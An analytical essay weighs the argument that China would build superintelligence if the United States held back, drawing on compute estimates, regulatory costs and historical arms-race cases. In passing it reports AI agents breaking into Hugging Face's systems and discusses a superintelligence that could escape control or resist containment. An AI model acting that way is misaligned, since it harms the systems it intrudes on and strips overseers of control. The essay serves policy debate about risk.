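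China's position may also improve with time. Alexander expects it to compete seriously in computing power by about 2035 and probably to overtake the United States after that, because it is better at manufacturing and at building power plants. Its chips could also be far cheaper. He puts Nvidia's profit margin on advanced chips at 90 percent, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $10,000. If Chinese chips became equally good and the government made Huawei sell them at little more than cost, American companies would pay about ten times as much as Chinese ones for the same computing power.

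This creates a problem for joint restraint too. Alexander points out that the United States is mostly building AI while China is mostly learning to build chips. If a treaty stopped both countries from training new models for ten years, China could spend the decade improving its chips and end it in a much better position than it started. A fair treaty would have to limit Chinese chip-making as well, compensate the United States in some other way, or wait until China had caught up. This is one of the better arguments for the security version, but it works against a long pause and is weak against a pause of a year or two.

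### How much China's progress depends on America

The estimates so far assume that Chinese companies would keep up their usual speed after American companies stopped. Arbel and Tokson give several reasons to doubt that. Researchers had speculated for years that letting a model think for longer would make it more capable, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether this would work on a large scale. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but every competitor could learn from the release of o1 alone that the idea was worth pursuing.

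Companies also learn from each other's products. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers, which costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models for this purpose. Anthropic has a commercial interest in complaining about imitators, but it is also in a position to know because it has the account records.

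Arbel and Tokson add that DeepSeek's V3 model often identifies itself as ChatGPT and reproduces jokes from OpenAI's GPT-4. This is weaker evidence of distillation, because the internet now contains so much of ChatGPT's writing that any new model will pick some of it up. DeepSeek also built some smaller versions of R1 on Llama, a model the American company Meta had released for anyone to use.

American companies also learn from Chinese ones. Meta reportedly set up special teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1. According to Arbel and Tokson, much of the American lead before o1 came from chips, data and money, and the new method shifted competition towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate for themselves. Alexander partly disagrees, because he sees no strong evidence that Chinese companies use computing power more efficiently than American ones. Strange Loop Canon expresses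 doubt that spying or the theft of finished models accounts for much of China's current progress.

Chinese companies would therefore probably slow down without American models to follow, but nobody has shown by how much. Suppose they are one year behind when American companies stop. They would catch up in one year at full speed, two years at half speed, and four years at quarter speed, though they might speed up again if their government decided that it could now win.

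China's dependence on America further weakens the futility version. It also weakens the other two, because building faster is a poor way to keep AI out of worse hands if American advances soon reach China. Arbel and Tokson conclude that the faster the United States develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have something comparable. A better way to protect a lead would be to guard technologies that don't spread easily. Arbel and Tokson mention the machines that print the most advanced chips and the design of stealth aircraft, where the leading countries have stayed ahead for decades.

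Even so, restraint by the United States would probably only delay superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The futility version would then be right about the distant future. But people who want a delay generally want time for safety research or a treaty, and a temporary delay can provide that.

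### What safety rules would cost

Most American politicians who say that China will win are responding to proposals to regulate AI, not to stop building it. Alexander looks at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill proposed by the policy analyst Dean Ball. All three would require the largest AI companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties, and tell the government if so.

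He bases his estimate of the tests' cost on the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already run similar tests and spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. Allowing for higher salaries, he supposes a big company would spend $25 million. He expected training GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most about 0.1 percent to the bill. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1 percent. He allows another 1 percent for the next set of proposals, which are outside safety audits and devices that report a chip's location.

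A company whose training runs cost 2 percent more can afford runs about 2 percent smaller. An advantage of 10 to 1 would then shrink to about 9.8 to 1. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, and time and computing power keep the same relation throughout, it is easy to work out how much of the lead each change would cost:

| Change | American advantage afterwards | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
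| Rules add 2% to training costs | 9.8 to 1 | 3 to 6 days |
| Rules add 10% | 9.1 to 1 | 15 to 30 days |
| Ten sets of rules add 10% each | 3.9 to 1 | 5 to 10 months |
| Chip exports cut the overall advantage to 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 8 to 17 months |

The first row is Alexander's own estimate. The third is the case he considers in which he is wrong by a factor of ten and ten such costs add up. The last row is for comparison, and the overall advantage would fall that far only after several years of large exports.

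Strange Loop Canon objects that the burden of a rule is mostly friction. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, but it slows down the rest by making them wait for approval. Alexander replied in a comment there that his 1 percent figure already included complexity, personnel and delay.

That answer is fair but limited, because the 1 percent figure came from unnamed people's impressions, and delay is hard to express as a share of costs. If a rule made a company wait three months before training its next model, the company would lose three months even if the paperwork cost almost nothing. The laws Alexander discusses don't impose a wait like that, so his conclusion about them is probably right. Anyone who claims that SB 53 would hand the lead to China should explain how it would cause months of delay.

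His estimate applies much less to stricter measures. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that tracking the location of chips would mean redesigning how companies sell chips and run data centres, and would cost far more than 1 percent. Another pointed out that some safety advocates want to limit training runs to the computing power used for the last generation of models. The cost of such a limit would grow every year as companies installed more chips they couldn't fully use. A moratorium would cost even more. So the security version of the argument fails as an objection to light rules, but it is still a serious objection to a unilateral stop.

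Alexander thinks light rules might even lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chip tracking would make smuggling harder. Strange Loop Canon replies that companies already guard models worth billions of dollars. But their security is probably inadequate, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put it well below the level needed to stop the best government hackers.

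Other kinds of regulation could do more damage. Alexander's example is a 2024 Colorado law that requires schools, hospitals and other institutions to assess every year whether the AI they use to make decisions discriminates. If China hopes to win by adopting AI sooner, rules that discourage ordinary organisations from using it could matter more than rules for a few rich developers.

### What the lead is worth

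Arbel and Tokson think the comparison with the space race fails because "winning" implies an end point, and AI development has none. The space race ended when somebody stood on the Moon, but whatever one country invents in AI, the other will have before long. A country could win for good only by using a temporary lead to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission. If American politicians intend any of this, they should tell voters.

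Arbel and Tokson are also sceptical that leading in AI would bring lasting economic dominance. A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, which makes the leader hard to dislodge. AI models mostly lack that advantage, and customers can switch to a cheaper or better one. Arbel and Tokson still think an American lead is worth having, as a lead in any important industry is. They object that politicians treat it as a reason to skip the cost-benefit analysis that every other technology gets.

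Alexander made a similar argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written while Joe Biden was president. Nobody asks which country won the race for electricity or cars. Some inventors got rich, and every developed country now has both. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, since a country that is two years behind has slightly worse AI rather than none.

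A lead would matter enormously, however, in a sudden takeoff, where AI improves itself so fast that a country six months ahead gains centuries' worth of new technology. But Alexander says everyone he knows who believes in such a takeoff also expects it to end in disaster, because nobody would have time to correct an AI that was rewriting itself overnight. People who want to win the race therefore tend to be inconsistent, treating AI as an ordinary technology when the subject is safety and as an all-powerful one when it is China.

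The argument applies to many politicians, but not to everyone who fears a Chinese lead. Amadori and colleagues use the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that AI will soon take over AI research, that any lead will then grow by itself, and that the leader will still control what it builds. People who hold this view are consistent, but they are betting that a system powerful enough to disarm China will do what Americans tell it.

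Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead would grow by itself. So far, each equal improvement in AI models has required a larger increase in computing power than the last, and an AI that improves itself would still have to wait for chips and electricity. The second country would start to catch up once its systems could improve themselves too. Their argument is reasonable, though it relies on past trends continuing through a change that might break them.

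A lead in AI could also matter more than a lead in stealth bombers but less than an overnight takeoff. A country with a year's lead in finding flaws in computer systems might be able to shut down a rival's power grid without being able to rule the world. Alexander allows that a lead could decide a badly timed war. This supports a modest version of the security argument, which could justify spending a lot on defence and accepting some risk, but not a large chance of killing everyone.

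### Whether Chinese control would be worse

The argument that AI would be in worse hands if China led has powerful supporters. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic say that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian countries do. US Vice President JD Vance has worried that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and the investor Marc Andreessen has written of a "much darker Chinese vision".

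They have good reasons to be afraid. China's leaders don't face competitive elections, they censor the press, and they have put Uyghurs in camps. AI could make such a government much harder to remove. A dictator today needs soldiers and police officers to carry out his orders, and he falls if enough of them refuse. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten feared that the Communist Party would rule more harshly if robots did this work, because it would no longer need anybody's approval.

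Americans can also try to stop a dangerous policy in ways that Chinese citizens can't. They can vote against it, sue, or resign and complain to newspapers, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic. If AI were going to lock in a country's values for a very long time, it would be better to start with a society where people can point out mistakes.

However, an American lead would do little for people inside China, because their government doesn't need superintelligence to watch them and censor what they write. It could do both with models a year or two older than the best American ones. The argument that AI would be in worse hands if China led therefore has to rest on harms that only a Chinese lead would make possible, chiefly the coercion of other countries. Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* denies that China will invade and topple the United States. That seems right for any ordinary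 lead, so the fear of enslavement again depends on China gaining a decisive one.

Whether a Chinese lead would be worse also depends on how the United States would handle a lead of its own. The White House's AI plan of 2025 makes American dominance its main goal. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* opposes an American victory on geopolitical grounds, leaving aside misuse and misalignment. People in countries that neither government consults may find the choice between an American and a Chinese lead less obvious than Americans do.

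*The Manhattan Trap* describes the danger of a coup in the United States, so an American victory might not be good for American democracy either. Elections and courts are real advantages, but they restrain people who need the cooperation of others. Superintelligence might remove that need for an American leader, just as it would for a Chinese one.

On the whole, American control still looks better for anyone who values free speech and elections, because the United States at least starts with both. But the difference is smaller and less certain than a simple choice between democracy and dictatorship suggests, and anyone making the worse-hands version of the argument has to estimate its size. Suppose someone thinks a future under Chinese leadership would be 95 percent as good as one under American leadership, and that extinction would be worth nothing. Preventing a Chinese lead would then justify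 at most five percentage points of extra extinction risk, even if American building were certain to prevent it. If they thought the Chinese-led future would be only half as good, the limit would be fifty percentage points.

### Whether China would be more careless

Which country leads doesn't matter if the AI escapes control, since an AI that pursues its own goals would serve neither government. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten ranked American control first, Chinese control second, and control by nobody last, a ranking many people would share. If the difference between Chinese control and control by nobody is much larger than the difference between American and Chinese control, racing China is a bad idea whenever it makes losing control noticeably more likely.

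A defender can answer that China would be more likely to lose control of its AI. The best reason to think so is the size of its lead, not Chinese values. If China overtook the United States, its lead would probably be small, at least at first, and both countries would be too rushed to test their systems properly. An American lead of a year or two could give the United States time to slow down. But it would have to use that time for safety, and politicians who object to losing even 1 percent of the lead seem unlikely to give up all of it.

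Some people expect the Communist Party to be more careful than Washington, because a party that tolerates no rivals has good reason to fear an AI it can't control. Another commenter at Astral Codex Ten describes an extensive Chinese system for keeping AI from harming the government. But that system is mainly meant to stop chatbots from writing things the Party dislikes, and a model can avoid forbidden subjects and still be dangerous. Officials may also hesitate to report bad news to their superiors.

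Published accidents don't settle whether a Chinese lead would be worse. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and one wouldn't expect that of a careful leader. Outsiders know a lot about it because OpenAI and independent investigators published reports. A Chinese company might have kept a similar accident quiet, so a shorter list of published Chinese accidents wouldn't prove that Chinese companies were safer.

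For anyone who fears Chinese carelessness, sharing safety research is also an easier remedy than racing. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues recommend giving this research away, as the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They also want Chinese experts in international discussions of AI safety. The argument for building first because China is careless is much weaker if the people making it refuse to help China improve its safety.

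### Whether rulers would keep their present motives

Alexander has a more unusual reply to the argument that AI would be in worse hands if China led. He argues in his essay on races that people's reasons for fearing particular rulers may no longer apply after a technological singularity, a period in which AI produces thousands of years' worth of progress in a few years. He says Xi Jinping put Uyghurs in camps because Xi feared they would revolt, but a ruler who controlled a superintelligence would have no reason for camps because nobody could revolt. With enough wealth for everyone, a ruler would only have to refrain from being a sadist, and Alexander thinks Xi, Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all pass that test. He doesn't think the choice between them is worth risking humanity's survival.

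One commenter at Astral Codex Ten offers some evidence for this. The Party is much less oppressive to the average citizen than it was under Mao, and the commenter attributes the change partly to better surveillance and greater prosperity, which have made the Party more secure. If security has already made the Party milder, complete security might make it milder still.

But people also oppress each other for reasons other than fear. Rulers have persecuted minorities who were no threat to them, out of religious conviction, contempt, or a wish to make everyone alike, and more power would make that easier. Dictatorships don't reliably become gentler once they are secure. Even under a kind ruler, everyone else would depend on him staying kind and on his successor being kind too.

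Alexander seems less relaxed about this in his later essay on safety rules. There he accepts the idea of a race for the sake of argument, but he also writes that people who appreciate what superintelligence could do are naturally reluctant to let dictators have it. The two essays are consistent if he thinks a dictator would be worse than a democracy but far better than extinction. That view is sensible, and it leaves the worse-hands version with some force, but not enough to justify a race that makes extinction much more likely.

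His claim also applies only to a world after a singularity. Before then, rulers would still face rivals, scarce resources and the threat of rebellion, and AI would give them better tools for dealing with all three. If AI turns out to be an important but ordinary technology, the singularity would never come and these conditions would persist. Present motives would then matter a great deal, although a Chinese lead would matter less because the United States could catch up.

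## Earlier technologies built because a rival might

Nobody can yet check whether China would build superintelligence if the United States held back, but historians can check some older predictions that a rival would go ahead. Four well-documented cases are the atomic bomb, the "missile gap" of around 1960, biological weapons after 1969 and the first babies with edited genes. In each case, later evidence shows what the rival was doing, how it responded and who gained.

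### The German atomic bomb

The American and British atomic bomb projects began out of fear of a German one. On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein writes that this fear peaked among American scientists in mid-1942. That June the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs were expected.

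Compton had no intelligence about the German project. He assumed, correctly, that German scientists understood the physics as well as his colleagues did. But the Germans decided not to make a bomb a priority at about the time the Americans moved from research to production. They thought it would cost more than they could afford and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. Wellerstein considers Compton's fear genuine and, up to 1942, reasonable, though he notes that it also helped Compton get the faster American programme he wanted.

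The Allies learned the truth gradually:

- By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was going nowhere.
- In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German atomic weapon was unlikely. He refused to treat the question as closed while reports about German raw materials remained unexplained.
- In June 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told congressmen that the country "had been in a serious race with Germany". In February he had said it probably still was in one.
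- In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of an intelligence mission that followed the Allied troops, found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons. This was eight months before the first American test, as he pointed out in a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

Groves continued to suspect that Germany was building a bomb until the Allies had seized the German scientists and their materials in the spring of 1945. His caution was reasonable, because spies can miss a hidden project. But a general can almost never get proof that a rival isn't building a weapon, and Wellerstein writes that the possibility of a German bomb "could be used to justify nearly anything". The Manhattan Project had also grown so large by then that a German equivalent would have been hard to overlook.

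Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler. He later recalled convincing himself that the only way to stop the Germans from using a bomb was to have one and threaten to retaliate (quoted in Miller 2005, *leaving manhatten project*). He asked to leave late in 1944, when he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren's obituary, *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail.

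Other scientists had also joined because of Germany, and *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay by Rotblat, describes why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists weren't troubled by moral scruples. Rotblat was writing forty years later, and historians have suggested he had other reasons for leaving. He admitted he couldn't promise to behave differently if the situation arose again.

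A strict lesser-evil defence requires stopping when the rival stops, as Rotblat did. The others could reply that Japan gave them a new reason to continue. Perhaps it was a good one, but it wasn't deterrence, because Japan had no atomic bomb. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, had told President Roosevelt in 1943 that planning to use the bomb on Japan would shift the project's emphasis.

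The American project had no effect on Germany's decision, but it did influence the Soviet Union, which had spies at Los Alamos. The Soviets gave their own small project top priority after Hiroshima and in 1949 tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. The United States gained a four-year atomic monopoly and, in the view of the bomb's defenders, a quicker end to the war. Private owners gained little. The chemical company DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, accepted reimbursement of its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

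The case is much stronger evidence against continuing a project after the reason for starting it has gone than against starting it at all. In 1942 the Allies were facing Hitler and had no good way of finding out what his physicists were doing, so it would be unfair to conclude that they should never have started.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. That December American intelligence judged that the Soviet programme for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) had an extremely high priority and might already be a crash programme. The agencies then argued for years about how many missiles it would produce. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) record what each had forecast in 1960:

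| Forecaster | Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the U.S. State Department's declassified *National Intelligence Estimate*. The Air Force's forecast for mid-1961 had been 8 to 20 times that number. Even the September estimate was probably too high, since historians usually count only four operational launch pads outside the test range.

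The Air Force, which operated America's long-range missiles, gave the highest forecast, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Self-interest may explain those differences, but the CIA had no missiles to buy and its forecast was still 6 to 15 times too high. A historical essay by the CIA (1975) attributes the overestimates to a huge gap in information, which spies, intercepted communications and photographs closed in late 1961. The forecasters knew that the Soviet Union could build ICBMs quickly and assumed that it would, much as Compton had assumed about Germany.

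Some of the evidence against the missile gap arrived before the 1960 presidential election. That April, an intelligence working group reported that the Soviet Union's only operational ICBM site was its test range. According to Military Wiki, the director of the CIA told John F. Kennedy in July that the agencies disagreed. Kennedy kept using the missile gap in his campaign, though at a briefing he had heard some alarming estimates and had not been told that the gap was false. *Missile gap* recounts that soon after Kennedy took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, examined satellite photographs himself and found no launchers.

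The United States kept building. By 1967 it had 1,054 ICBMs and another 656 missiles on submarines. In a speech that year, McNamara said the country wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal with better information about Soviet plans. But he had known since 1961 that the Soviet force was small. He was insuring against what the Soviet Union might build later, which was much harder to rule out with photographs.

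American analysts expected the Soviet Union to respond. The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22* (1963) concluded that Moscow wasn't trying to match American numbers but was far from willing to accept inferiority. The analysts thought it would look for other ways to compensate, such as missile defences. A later estimate in the U.S. State Department records put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964. The Soviet force overtook the American one around 1970.

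The American build-up probably helped cause the Soviet one, as models of arms races would predict. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, quotes a study based on interviews with former Soviet planners, nearly all of whom said that new Soviet weapons in the early 1960s were mainly reactions to American ones. Moscow's retreat in the Cuban missile crisis and the ambitions of its own generals must have mattered too. So a false belief that the Soviet Union was racing may have contributed to its later build-up. Meanwhile, Kennedy gained a campaign issue, the Air Force gained missiles, and companies such as Boeing and Lockheed won large contracts.

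### Biological weapons after 1969

The case that best supports the rejoinder began on 25 November 1969, when President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its research to defence. The United States destroyed its stocks without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Britain proposed a treaty, and in April 1972 all three countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or possessing such weapons. The convention took effect in March 1975.

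In written testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) reports that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971, months before Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme grew to 40 or 50 sites, some of which could together have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Soviet scientists used genetic engineering to make germs deadlier, hardier and better able to resist antibiotics and vaccines.

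In October 1989 the director of one of the main institutes defected to Britain and described the programme. Over the next two years American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister about it as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed and promised to abolish it, but he left the officers who had run it in their posts. In 2014 three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

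Anyone who predicted in 1969 that the Soviet Union would carry on regardless was right. Unilateral and joint restraint both failed, though the treaty was weak because the American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site inspections and a ban on research from the British draft. In slides for a 2013 University of Maryland book presentation, Leitenberg concludes that without verification a state can cheat successfully for 18 years.

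American restraint may even have made the expansion more attractive. One Soviet motive listed in the slides is the chance to gain a "unilateral advantage" once the American programme had ended. Zilinskas identifies six factors behind the decision, including a military that wanted any new Western technology and a good chance of keeping the Soviet programme secret. The American withdrawal isn't one of them, but he considers Soviet distrust of it important.

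Another factor was that Soviet biologists needed money. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, wanted to catch up with Western genetics. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure the remark is genuine, but former weapons scientists mostly agree that Ovchinnikov had the most influence in winning support for the programme.

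The Soviet programme had its own version of this argument. Scientists at military institutes heard that "US is doing it; your job is to defend the Motherland". KGB officers told civilian scientists much the same thing but never showed them evidence. Zilinskas believes the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the American programme had ended. The Soviet claim about the United States was therefore false, unlike the prediction about the Soviet Union, and it came partly from people whose budgets depended on it.

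The United States helped spread that falsehood. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the Army used a double agent until mid-1971 to tell Moscow that a secret American programme was continuing. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that false beliefs about American weapons may have led the Soviet Union to produce far more anthrax. Leitenberg later concluded from interviews that the deception hadn't affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. These claims could both be true, since making more anthrax and violating the treaty were separate decisions. But the deception makes the case a poor test of unilateral restraint, because the United States was telling Moscow that it hadn't stopped.

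The weapons seem to have brought the Soviet Union little advantage. Its bombers and bomblets couldn't reach any of the United States except Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for its ICBMs. In 1990 its stockpiles still held only ordinary strains, although it had tested genetically modified ones. It never used the weapons in a war, and because it kept them secret, they couldn't deter or intimidate anyone. The best-known deaths they caused were in Sverdlovsk, where anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in 1979 and killed more than 60 Soviet citizens.

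The Soviet biological weapons might still have mattered in a war. Zilinskas, drawing on conjectures by former scientists, suggests that the Soviet Union might have spread plague or smallpox among the survivors of a nuclear war, or used the Marburg virus against China. He thinks NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for attacks on their people, livestock and crops. The weapons could have killed millions of people, so it is only partly reassuring that nobody used them.

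An American biological arsenal probably would not have reduced this danger. The United States could already threaten nuclear retaliation, and Nixon's policy allowed it to work on vaccines. The Soviet Union had also learned a great deal from the American programme. Leitenberg finds that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one visible in earlier American work, and the Soviet bomblet closely resembled American designs that the Pentagon had carelessly made public. Continuing the American programme would have given Soviet scientists more to copy and created a second source of accidents.

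The case therefore supports the prediction that a rival will build, but gives little reason to build too. A defender of the reply can fairly object that the United States could safely give up biological weapons because it still had nuclear weapons. A country that gave up superintelligence might have nothing comparable to rely on, especially if a rival's AI could disable its nuclear weapons.

### He Jiankui's edited babies

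Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting child can pass on. In 2015 a team in Guangzhou reported editing human embryos that couldn't have developed into babies. Some Western commentators expected China to be the first to go further, because they thought its rules were looser. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen who had trained in the United States, announced the birth of the first babies with edited genes, whom he had tried to make immune to HIV.

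According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2019), He Jiankui's team forged an ethics certificate, recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV, and produced three babies. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000), and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. The court said they had acted for "personal fame and gain". China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports that the court also found he had turned to editing embryos after learning that it could bring commercial benefits.

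The prediction about China correctly described one scientist, He Jiankui, but not the government. In 2003 China's health ministry had prohibited editing human embryos for reproduction, according to a CBS News report quoted in KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*. But the prohibition was weak enough that the court instead convicted He of practising medicine illegally. Since March 2021, implanting an edited embryo has been a specific crime in China, with a sentence of up to seven years, and government guidelines issued in 2024 rule out clinical research of this kind.

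Xinhua is a state news agency, and blaming three men may have spared some officials scrutiny. Still, the government punished the men instead of turning their work into a national programme.

Other countries' restraint didn't stop He Jiankui from creating gene-edited babies, but his announcement didn't start a race either. Western governments didn't legalise the practice to keep up with China, probably because being first gave a country no power over its neighbours and very little money. He Jiankui lost his job and went to prison, and the children faced unknown health risks they had never agreed to. In AI too, a reckless Chinese company isn't the same as a Chinese government determined to build, and the government might stop the company.

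### Why four cases can't give a rate

| Case | Was the prediction about the rival right? | Effect of building or refraining |
|---|---|---|
| German bomb | No, though it was reasonable in 1942 | Building didn't affect Germany but sped up the Soviet bomb |
| Missile gap | No | Building probably encouraged a later Soviet build-up |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Refraining didn't stop the Soviet programme |
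| Edited babies | Yes for one scientist, no for the government | Refraining didn't stop He, but no race followed |

Four cases are too few to tell how often such predictions come true. Two of the four were correct, but even if the cases were independent and picked at random, that result would be compatible (at the usual 95 percent level) with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent. The count also depends on whether "China" means He Jiankui or his government.

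These cases are also not a random sample. They are famous, partly because something surprising happened in each. They are not independent, since three involve the United States and the Soviet Union within thirty years of each other. Secret programmes that nobody discovered are missing, as are weapons that two countries quietly decided not to build.

A different choice of cases could easily change the result. The United States decided in 1950 to develop the hydrogen bomb partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would, and Soviet physicists were working on one. In 1971 Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner despite warnings about foreign competition. The British and French built Concorde and the Soviet Union built the Tu-144, but the United States had few regrets about its decision.

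The cases are more useful for showing how people misjudge rivals. Compton and the missile forecasters assumed too quickly that a rival would do what it could do. Groves and McNamara then carried on after the evidence had changed, because they could still imagine a threat. The biological weapons treaty shows the opposite danger, since a rival's signature is weak evidence of compliance if nobody can inspect its laboratories.

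### How AI differs

Governments owned the bombs, missiles and biological weapons, and an official who cancelled a programme didn't lose a personal fortune. Private companies are building most advanced AI, and some of their owners have billions of dollars at stake. If those owners learned that China had given up on superintelligence, they would have a much stronger financial reason to continue than DuPont had with its one-dollar fee. A national AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project might reduce that incentive, but Groves didn't want to stop either, even though he had no shares.

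AI also has great commercial value. The United States lost very little when it gave up biological weapons, but a country that gave up advanced AI would lose products that people want and perhaps new medicines. China would want those benefits even if it didn't fear the United States, so it is more likely to keep developing useful AI whatever the United States does, though useful AI needn't be superintelligent.

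Checking what a rival is doing with AI may be harder than it was with missiles. Soviet launchers were large enough to see from space, and satellites settled the missile gap within months of Kennedy's inauguration. Germ laboratories could be hidden inside civilian institutes, some of which did real civilian work as cover. AI falls between the two, because satellites can find a very large data centre but can't show what its chips are doing. An AI treaty without inspectors could therefore fail in the same way the biological weapons treaty did.

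The biggest difference is that the winner of a race to superintelligence might lose control of it. After the United States won the race for the atomic bomb, Americans still decided whether to drop it. Germs are a closer comparison, since they can leak from a laboratory or spread back to the country that used them. Zilinskas reasons that the Soviet Union would have had to avoid using contagious agents such as smallpox against China, because they could easily have reached neighbouring countries. But a superintelligence might also make plans or resist attempts to contain it, which germs can't do. In 1942 the Allies had good reason to think the worst outcome was for Hitler to get the bomb first, but building superintelligence first could be just as bad as a rival doing so.

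## How the rejoinder has been used in AI policy, 2023 to 2026

American technology companies were warning about Chinese competition years before anyone proposed pausing AI. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in 2018, after a scandal over misused Facebook data, a press photographer photographed his notes, which included a reply to any suggestion of breaking up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Zuckerberg also warned that requiring people's consent for facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

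In 2021 a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook claimed that a set of antitrust bills would endanger national security. Twelve former defence officials then signed a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies. In 2022 the US Chamber of Commerce objected to a federal privacy bill, arguing that the country was in a race with China to lead in AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours tighter rules for big technology companies, collected these and other examples in 2023.

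The institute replied that China was not the lawless competitor these people described. Beijing was taking antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent and writing data protection laws, though the institute didn't claim that those laws were adequate. These disputes were all about ordinary business regulation, and the reply about China was already in regular use in them when people began to worry publicly about extinction.

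### The 2023 call for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio were among those who signed.

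At about the same time, a Microsoft executive told Vox that Chinese institutions wouldn't slow down. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said a six-month pause would simply benefit China. That June, according to Transformer, the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay against AI safety regulation in which he called China winning global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI."

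Supporters of the pause could answer that the letter was addressed to Chinese laboratories too, and that no Chinese company then had a model as good as GPT-4. China also restricted its own companies, which from August 2023 had to pass a government security review before offering a chatbot to the public. Baidu waited until the end of that month to open its chatbot to everyone. But the review was mostly about what chatbots might say, and it delayed releases rather than training, so it is weak evidence that China would have joined the pause.

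No leading laboratory paused. Musk announced an AI company, xAI, four months after the letter. In November China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks. China's signature showed that it would discuss the subject but committed it to very little. Neither government had proposed a pause to the other, so nobody learned whether China would have refused one.

### A Californian bill and a Manhattan Project

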